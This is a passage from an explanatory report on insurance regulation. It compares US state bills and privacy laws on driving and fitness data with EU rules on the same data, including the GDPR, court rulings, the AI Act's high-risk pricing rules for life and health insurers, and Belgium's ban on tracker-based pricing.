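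Supporters also emphasized safety. Damian Kevitt, whose group Streets Are For Everyone sponsored the bill, told Capitol Weekly (*Driving data bill stalls…again*, 2026) that drivers would be "literally getting paid to drive safer". The evidence that monitoring reduces claims partly supports his claim, although not every driver would have saved money.

The insurance department objected that insurers might escape responsibility for privacy violations by outside data companies, which the department does not oversee. The advocacy group Consumer Watchdog, whose founder wrote Proposition 103, feared that data brokers could identify the people in "de-identified" records. Its director, Carmen Balber, also said that driving scores would undermine the proposition's promise that the public can see what goes into a rate. The bill's text gives some support to Balber's objection, because insurers would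 have had to show the commissioner their scoring models, but material they submitted would have been kept confidential.

Another concern was the discount for good drivers. Proposition 103 guarantees at least 20% off to people with good official records (Darmiento, 2026, *Bill that would have allowed insurers to track driving habits dies*). Under the bill, a qualifying driver who joined a telematics program would have kept the discount for the first policy term, but after that the insurer could have based it on driving data. Someone who paid $1,200 after a 20% discount could then have owed $1,500 without getting a ticket. That driver could have left the program, but might not have known in advance that the discount was at risk.

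The two sides also disagreed about whether the legislature had the power to pass the bill. The legislature can amend Proposition 103 only by a two-thirds vote and only to further the proposition's purposes. Supporters said the proposition never defined "driving safety record", so the bill merely offered a modern way to measure it. Balber said lawmakers who wanted to change what the public can learn about rates should ask the voters. Courts have struck down several earlier amendments, so a lawsuit would have been likely.

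According to CalMatters' *AB 311* (2026), the Senate Appropriations Committee held the bill on August 13, 2026, which ended its chances for the session. The committee gave no clear public reason, but one senator pointed to the insurance department's estimate that it would need 14 more staff and about $3.6 million a year. An insurers' lobbyist said negotiations with the department had nearly succeeded, so a similar bill may well return.

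### Maryland and compulsory monitoring

Maryland allows driving scores but restricts compulsory monitoring. An insurer can require a driver to join a telematics program only if all the policies it sells are monitored, and it must disclose this in its advertising, when someone applies and at each renewal.

Senate Bill 351, *Private Passenger Motor Vehicle Insurance* (Maryland General Assembly, 2026), would have removed that exception. It would also have required insurers to let customers correct or appeal their data, and barred insurers from using driving data to cancel, refuse or decline to renew a policy. The state regulator would have had to limit what insurers could collect.

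The Maryland Insurance Administration (2026) supported the sections on disclosure, appeals and oversight. It took no position on the ban on using driving data to refuse or cancel policies. It thought the ban would effectively end compulsory programs. Some carmakers and several small technology-based insurers sell only monitored policies, and the regulator warned that the ban might leave drivers with fewer telematics products.

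Insurers opposed the bill. The American Property Casualty Insurance Association (2026) called it the most extensive set of restrictions on telematics in the country. It argued that nobody has to choose an insurer that requires monitoring, because drivers can buy from a traditional one. That argument would be weaker if safer drivers moved to monitored policies and traditional policies became expensive as a result.

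APCIA also overstated the bill's effect when it complained that riskier drivers "would not face any consequences". An insurer could still have charged a reckless driver more at renewal, though it could not have dropped the driver because of the data. The group's objection about timing was stronger. The bill barred premium increases in a policy's first six months, which could have prevented an insurer from offering a trial period and then setting a price based on the results.

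The Senate passed the bill 30 to 13 on March 5, 2026. It then died in the House Judiciary Committee, which had scheduled a hearing for March 31, according to LegiScan's *Private Passenger Motor Vehicle Insurance* (2026). An earlier version passed the Senate 47 to 0 in 2025 before a different House committee rejected it. Maryland's existing rule therefore remains in force, including the exception for companies that sell only monitored policies.

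### Privacy laws that leave insurers out

State privacy laws have begun to restrict the companies that supply behavioral data. Washington's My Health My Data Act, passed in 2023, covers health information that HIPAA does not. This includes facts that an algorithm infers from other data, such as whether a watch maker's customer is pregnant. A company generally needs consent to collect more health data than a requested service requires, and a separate signed authorization to sell the data.

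Oregon changed its privacy law in 2025 to cover carmakers of any size that handle data from people's use of their vehicles. It also banned the sale of precise location data, even with the driver's consent. Maryland has a similar ban on selling sensitive data. These laws would make it harder to repeat GM's data sales there, and they apply to companies that the Federal Trade Commission's order against GM does not bind.

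Insurers are often exempt from state privacy laws. Many of these laws leave out either financial companies or the data they handle under the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a 1999 federal financial privacy law that also covers insurers. Oregon's law exempts insurers by name, and Washington's exempts information that the state's insurance privacy rules already govern. California's exemption is narrower and depends on the data, so an insurer may have to follow the general privacy law for data about visitors to its website but not for information it collects to issue a policy.

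These exemptions exist because insurers already have their own privacy rules, but those rules were written mainly for application forms and medical files. Under NAIC's model rule, an insurer generally needs permission to disclose health information, with exceptions for ordinary insurance work such as underwriting. NAIC published a full revision of the rule for comment in July 2026, according to its *2026 Summer National Meeting* (2026). States would still have to adopt the final version.

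As a result, a carmaker in Oregon cannot legally sell a record of where someone drove, while an insurer that collects the same record through its own app follows different and often looser rules. The insurer's customer at least knows who has the data. But a customer who joined for a discount may not expect the insurer to keep the record long afterward, which most states allow.

### Which gaps remain?

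The most important gap in car insurance law is probably the lack of a required test for unequal effects. Regulators can ask whether a driving score predicts claims, but outside New York they seldom expect an insurer to look for an equally useful score that does less harm to one group. Colorado could fill this gap for its own drivers by finishing its rules. Home insurance would need another regulation because the current one does not cover it.

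The legal gap is wider for life insurance, but it has mattered less so far because few life insurers use tracker data to set prices. If predictions from this data improve, a company could start using them without approval from Congress or, in most states, a regulator. Lawmakers might find it easier to set limits now, before insurers build products that depend on the data.

Data vendors are also hard for insurance regulators to oversee, because a company that sells scores to insurers is usually not an insurer. The Fair Credit Reporting Act gives people some rights over their files, but it does not require anyone to test a score for bias. Foley's *NAIC Fall Meeting Update* reported that the NAIC's first draft of a vendor framework would have required vendors to register with states before insurers could use their data. By March 2026 regulators were considering narrower requirements, as Foley's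 *NAIC Spring 2026 Meeting* (2026) reported, and had agreed to start with pricing and underwriting. Their July draft covered only property and casualty insurance, which includes car and home policies but not life.

The cost of refusing to be monitored is harder to regulate. AB 311 would have banned penalties for drivers who declined, but a discount for monitored drivers can have the same effect as a penalty. Regulators could require insurers to show in their rate filings how much of each discount comes from lower claims among monitored drivers and how much from higher prices for everyone else.

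## What does EU law allow and forbid?

EU law lets insurers base prices on behavior, but they need a legal reason to use the data, and for health data that usually means the customer's explicit consent. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers every kind of insurance. The AI Act adds duties for life and health insurers from December 2027 but leaves out car and home insurance. Member states can set stricter rules. Belgium, for example, bans life and health insurers from basing prices on tracker data.

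### A fitness discount under the GDPR

Under EU law, an insurer needs one of six legal grounds to use personal data, including consent and the need to perform a contract. A car insurer can often rely on the contract if a customer has chosen a policy priced by driving, since it cannot calculate the price without driving data.

A life insurer usually can't do the same with data from a watch. The GDPR forbids the use of data about health, ethnicity and several other sensitive subjects unless a narrower exception applies, and a contract with the customer doesn't qualify. The insurer will normally need explicit consent, such as a signed statement that specifically covers the watch data. National law can provide other exceptions, as in Ireland, which lets insurers use health data when a policy requires it.

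The insurer must also tell customers what the data is for, and it can't later use the data for an incompatible purpose. Someone who shared workout data to earn a discount has not agreed to let the claims department search it for signs of an old illness. The insurer may collect only the data it needs and keep it only as long as necessary. Some insurers in Maryland keep driving data indefinitely, which would be hard to justify under EU law.

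The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, has suggested a way to limit data collection in usage-based car insurance. The car or a separate telematics company would calculate the driving score and send the insurer only that score, so the insurer could set a price without learning where the customer parked.

### Is consent free if refusing costs money?

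Consent is valid only if people can refuse or withdraw it without suffering for it. Under the GDPR, consent is especially doubtful when a contract requires people to agree to data use that the contract doesn't need. The GDPR does not ban incentives, but the European Data Protection Board says a company that offers one must be able to show that consent was still freely given.

In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the closest ruling, the EU's Court of Justice said that Facebook must offer an equivalent service, "if necessary for an appropriate fee", to users who refuse unnecessary data use. By the same reasoning, an insurer could probably reward customers who accept monitoring if it also sold an unmonitored policy at a reasonable price. The Court has not decided how large the price difference can be.

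Whether consent to share data for a discount is free should depend partly on how the insurer funds the discount. The money may come from lower claims among active customers or from a higher standard price for people who refuse. Since the insurer has to prove that consent was free, a privacy regulator could reasonably ask where the money comes from.

Contract law can also limit these programs. In 2024 Germany's Federal Court of Justice struck down terms that linked a disability policy to Generali's Vitality program, partly because customers could not tell how their behavior would affect the price.

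### When ordinary data counts as health data

In *OT* (2022), the Court of Justice considered a Lithuanian anti-corruption law that required some people to declare their interests. An official body published the declarations online, including the names of spouses and partners. Readers could work out a person's sexual orientation from a partner's name, even though no declaration stated it. The Court held that data that indirectly reveals a sensitive fact gets the same protection as data that reveals it directly.

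In *Lindenapotheke* (2024), the Court applied similar reasoning to shopping and held that an online order for medicine is health data, even if the medicine needs no prescription and the buyer might be ordering it for someone else. A European insurer that set premiums using people's pharmacy purchases would therefore face the same restrictions as one that used their medical records.

An insurer that uses a year of step counts to estimate someone's risk of death is plainly using them as health data, even though a single day's count reveals little about a person's health.

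It is unclear how far *OT* extends. Parking records can reveal dialysis, and grocery orders can reveal a pregnancy, so a literal reading would make almost any detailed record sensitive. Under a narrower reading, it would depend on whether the company actually draws the inference. Insurers can avoid much of this uncertainty by collecting less data, which is another advantage of receiving only a driving score.

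### Who makes an automated decision?

The GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to decisions with legal or similarly serious effects that a computer makes alone. A refusal of life insurance would almost certainly qualify, but the loss of a €60 discount might not. A company can still automate such decisions if necessary for a contract, if a law allows it, or if the person explicitly consents. For health data, the contract exception is again not enough. Under the contract and consent exceptions, people can give their side, contest the decision and ask for a human to review it.

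In the *SCHUFA* case (2023), a lender refused a German woman a loan after receiving her score from SCHUFA, a large credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and the lender made the decision. The Court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

This could make it hard for European data brokers to sell driving scores the way LexisNexis did. If insurers relied heavily on a broker's score, the broker would need its own exception, probably the driver's explicit consent or a law authorizing the scoring, because it has no contract with the driver. An insurer also can't avoid the rule by having an employee approve every score without looking at it.

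A later ruling, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), gives customers a right to an understandable explanation of how a company used their data to reach an automated decision. The Court said a complex formula would not be enough. An insurer that set prices using an unlabeled list of numbers from a watch model would struggle to meet this standard.

These rules may become looser. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a package of changes to the GDPR and other digital laws. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) describes the package as an attempt to cut businesses' compliance costs. One change would let companies rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the decision.

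### What the AI Act requires of life and health insurers

The AI Act, passed in 2024, lists risk assessment and pricing for individuals in life and health insurance as a high-risk use of AI. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) interpret this broadly. They count decisions about exclusions, deductibles and whether to offer cover at all as risk assessment, and they include systems that only predict costs for a group whose members then pay the same premium. They also include long-term care insurance, personal pensions, and accident and sickness insurance.

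The draft leaves out AI that handles claims. It also leaves out AI that helps design life insurance products, even if it uses behavioral data, as long as the AI does not assess individuals.

The Act divides the duties between the company that develops a system and the company that uses it. An insurer that builds its own model has both sets:

- **Developers** must manage the system's risks, check its training data for bias, document how it works and test its accuracy. They must also design it so that people can oversee it. For insurance, they assess their own compliance and do not need an outside auditor.
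- **Users** must assign competent people to oversee the system, keep its logs for at least six months and tell customers that it is involved in decisions about them. Before first using it, insurers must also assess how it could affect people's fundamental rights.

A customer can ask what part the system played in a decision that significantly harmed them. Breaking these rules can cost a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

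Insurers and regulators still disagree about what counts as AI. The Actuarial Association of Europe wants the Commission to exclude traditional techniques such as mortality tables and generalized linear models, which include the claims formula car insurers use to weigh braking and speed. *EC Guidelines on Classifying High-Risk AI Systems* (Hadjistyllis, 2026) summarizes the association's argument that these methods are transparent and that the test should be how autonomously a system acts. The association also wants an actuary's approval to count as human oversight.

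A simple formula is easier to inspect than a neural network, but the formula in the earlier night-driving example was simple, and it still added $120 to drivers' premiums because of who else drove at night. If the Commission accepted the actuaries' argument, it would exempt many of the models insurers use now, whatever their effects on different groups.

### The new deadline

These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to December 2, 2027, because the technical standards and national authorities that companies needed were not ready. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had so far published only one standard, on quality management.

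In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Raposo (2026) calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and says they only delay the problem. She argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the amendments did not fix this. Customers, by contrast, have reason to object to the delay itself, since they have to wait 16 months longer for protection.

Customers may wait even longer if their insurer already has a system in place. The rules cover a system in use before the deadline only if its design changes significantly afterward. A life insurer could launch a tracker-based model in November 2027 and avoid the new duties for years. It would probably have to update the model eventually as watches and customers changed, but it is unclear how large an update would count as significant.

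An amendment to EU law could help detect discrimination sooner. It lets companies use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to find and correct bias in any AI system, not only high-risk ones. They may do this only when it is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic data, would not work, and they must delete the sensitive data afterward. The amendment could give car insurers the information they need to calculate a discrimination-free price, but it doesn't require them to do so.

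### Why are car and home insurance left out?

The AI Act treats insurance pricing as high-risk only for life and health insurance. Many guides wrongly claim that it treats all insurance pricing this way, according to Burning Cost (2026), a blog about insurance pricing. An early draft by EU governments in 2021 covered premiums for all kinds of insurance, but they narrowed it to life and health the next year. The Act's stated reason for covering those two is that a badly designed system could affect people's health and livelihoods and exclude them from cover.

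This is a weak explanation for leaving out car insurance. The Commission describes essential services as those people need to participate fully in society, and many people need a car to get to work and must insure it by law. A better argument is that mistakes in car insurance are easier to undo, because a driver can usually change insurers within a year, while a life insurance price may last for decades.

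Car and home insurers must still obey the Act's ban on social scoring, which covers unjustified or disproportionate treatment based on people's behavior. The Commission gave two insurance examples in its February 2025 guidelines. An insurer may charge a driver more for speeding if the increase is proportionate to the risk. But a life insurer may not use AI to raise someone's premium because of unrelated spending records from a bank. The second example suggests that an insurer would need good evidence that purchases are linked to risk before using them to set premiums.

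Other insurers may also fall under the high-risk rules if they infer health from a person's body. According to Osborne Clarke's *EU draft guidelines sharpen high-risk AI classification for medtech and digital health* (2026), the Commission's draft treats systems that infer health from signals such as gait or heartbeat as high-risk in their own right. If a car insurer analyzed a customer's gait for signs of illness, that system might therefore count as high-risk, although the insurer's ordinary driving score would not.

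In August 2025, EIOPA issued an opinion on AI governance that covers AI systems outside the high-risk list. It gives national supervisors guidance on applying existing insurance law to AI. Under the opinion, insurers should first assess how much harm a system could do, then match their controls to the risk. They should also look for bias, keep records, monitor results, explain decisions in terms customers can understand, and give people a way to complain.

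Like the NAIC's model bulletin in the US, the opinion creates no new legal duties and sets no limit on how much prices may differ between groups.

### Sex, driving and the Test-Achats ruling

EU law has banned different premiums for men and women since December 21, 2012. A 2004 directive had already set this as the general rule but let countries exempt insurers that had good actuarial data. Although sex predicted claims, the Court of Justice struck down the exemption in *Test-Achats* (2011), a case brought by a Belgian consumer group. The court objected that the exemption had no time limit and so could have kept unequal premiums legal forever.

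Behavioral data can bring back much of the price gap between men and women. Suppose an insurer used to charge young men €900 and young women €600, and moved to €750 for both after the ruling. It then starts charging €1,000 to drivers who often speed and €500 to everyone else. If 70% of the men and 30% of the women often speed, men pay €850 on average and women €650. The new gap of €200 is two-thirds of the old one, even though the insurer doesn't ask anyone's sex.

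This is probably legal. Commission guidelines on the ruling let insurers use a factor that is linked to sex if it is a genuine risk factor in its own right. For example, insurers may use engine size even though men tend to drive more powerful cars. Speeding meets that test more clearly than engine size does. A man who drives slowly also now pays €500 instead of €750.

Some evidence suggests that behavior can replace sex as a predictor. In *Telematics and Gender Discrimination*, Ayuso, Guillen and Pérez-Marín (2016) studied young drivers with usage-based policies. Men had their first at-fault accident sooner than women, but the difference was no longer significant once the researchers accounted for how far people drove each day. The claims model described earlier suggests that behavior can't replace sex.

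Life insurance could be a harder case because women live longer on average and Apple's watch model could identify sex almost perfectly. A pricing model built on similar data might learn to charge men more simply because they are men, and the engine-size example would not justify that.

### Laws that open data and laws that close it

The GDPR restricts how companies share personal data, but other EU laws make sharing easier. Since September 2025, the Data Act has let people who own or rent connected products get the data those products generate and have it sent to a company they choose. A driver could tell a carmaker to send braking records to an insurer, which may use them only for the purpose the driver agreed to. The Act covers readings from the product but not scores that a company infers from them.

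This gives drivers more control than GM's customers had, and it could help small insurers that can't afford their own monitoring devices. It could also speed up unraveling by making a good record easier to share.

A proposed regulation on financial data access, known as FiDA, would have gone further by requiring banks and insurers to pass on customer records at the customer's request. Under the timetable in the European Commission's *Options for finalising trilogue negotiations* (2026), an unofficial paper from April, car insurance data would have come first, two years after the law took effect. Most other insurance data would have followed after four years at the earliest.

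On November 4, 2026, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal within six months. It said there had been no negotiations since June 2025 and that it saw no prospect of a majority among governments, according to Domain Brief's *Die EU-Kommission will den Entwurf zum Zugang zu Finanzdaten zurückziehen* (2026).

German insurers welcomed the decision. The head of their association said no customer had asked for such expensive data highways (IT Finanzmagazin, *EU will bei FIDA den Stecker ziehen*, 2026). A German banking group said FiDA would have opened Europe's financial data to foreign technology companies, but Nolan (*AI's Back Door to Finance*, 2026) argues that abandoning it could help American technology giants most. The withdrawal makes it harder for insurance customers to take their records to a rival insurer. It also ends a plan for EIOPA to write guidelines on how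 insurers could use the shared data to price life and health cover.

The European Health Data Space, a 2025 regulation, will open medical records and data from wellness apps to researchers and companies, mostly from 2029. But nobody may use data obtained this way to exclude people from insurance or change their premiums. For example, an insurer that wanted to price customers with a mortality model like the one Munich Re tested on UK Biobank could not use the system to build it. The ban does not stop an insurer from asking applicants for their own watch data.

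### Belgium's ban

Belgium banned this in December 2020, with probably the strictest national law of its kind. The law covers health insurance and individual life insurance. Insurers may not refuse applicants or charge them more because they won't use a connected device that collects data on their health or lifestyle. Insurers also may not base acceptance, price or the extent of cover on whether a customer shares the data, or on what the data shows. Discounts based on step counts are therefore illegal, even for customers who want them.

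The law bans both discounts for sharing data and penalties for refusing. This prevents unraveling, in which low-risk customers share their data to get a discount and insurers then charge more to those who don't. As a result, people do not pay more because they cannot walk far or afford a fitness watch.

The Belgian law disadvantages customers whose habits are better than their medical records suggest. A smoker who exercises can't use data from a watch to show that their risk is lower than that of a smoker who doesn't. Insurers may still ask about smoking and illness, so the law does not create full solidarity. It also does not cover car insurance, which makes some sense because the evidence that tracking makes driving safer is much stronger than the evidence that it lengthens lives.

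### How does the EU compare with the US?

| | EU | US |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | Usually explicit for health data; other data needs a legal ground, which may be a contract | Often not required; an insurer can buy a driving report without the driver's permission |
| Types of insurance | Privacy law covers all; the AI Act's pricing rules cover only life and health | Health insurance has the strictest limits on pricing, and life insurance has few |
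| Proof of fairness | Insurers must justify their data use, and often their unequal effects on women or ethnic groups | Insurers mainly have to show that prices match expected costs |

The difference in consent rules matters most when data comes from a third party. A European carmaker that sold driving data to brokers, as GM did, would have needed a legal ground for each sale, and a customer pressing a single button at the dealership would probably not have provided one. In the US, governments mostly had to argue that GM had misled people. EU and US law are more alike once a customer has knowingly joined an insurer's own program, because both generally allow a discount in return for data.

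The EU puts life and health insurance in the same high-risk category, whereas American law prevents most health insurers from pricing by fitness but lets life insurers do it fairly freely. EU law regulates how insurers build and use their models, but leaves national laws to decide whether they may charge unhealthy people more. Private health insurance is less important in much of Europe because of public health systems.

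EU law often puts more of the burden of proving fairness on the insurer than most American states do. If a customer presents facts that suggest discrimination by sex or ethnicity, the insurer must prove there was none. When a neutral factor such as night driving puts one group at a disadvantage, the insurer must show that using it is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. New York's search for less discriminatory alternatives is similar, but most American states require only that the factor predict costs.

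American regulators often see car and home insurance rates before customers pay them. EU law generally forbids governments to require advance approval of premiums, or even routine notice of them. European drivers have stronger rights over their own data, but this restriction may make it harder for them to gather evidence that a pricing formula treats a whole group unfairly.
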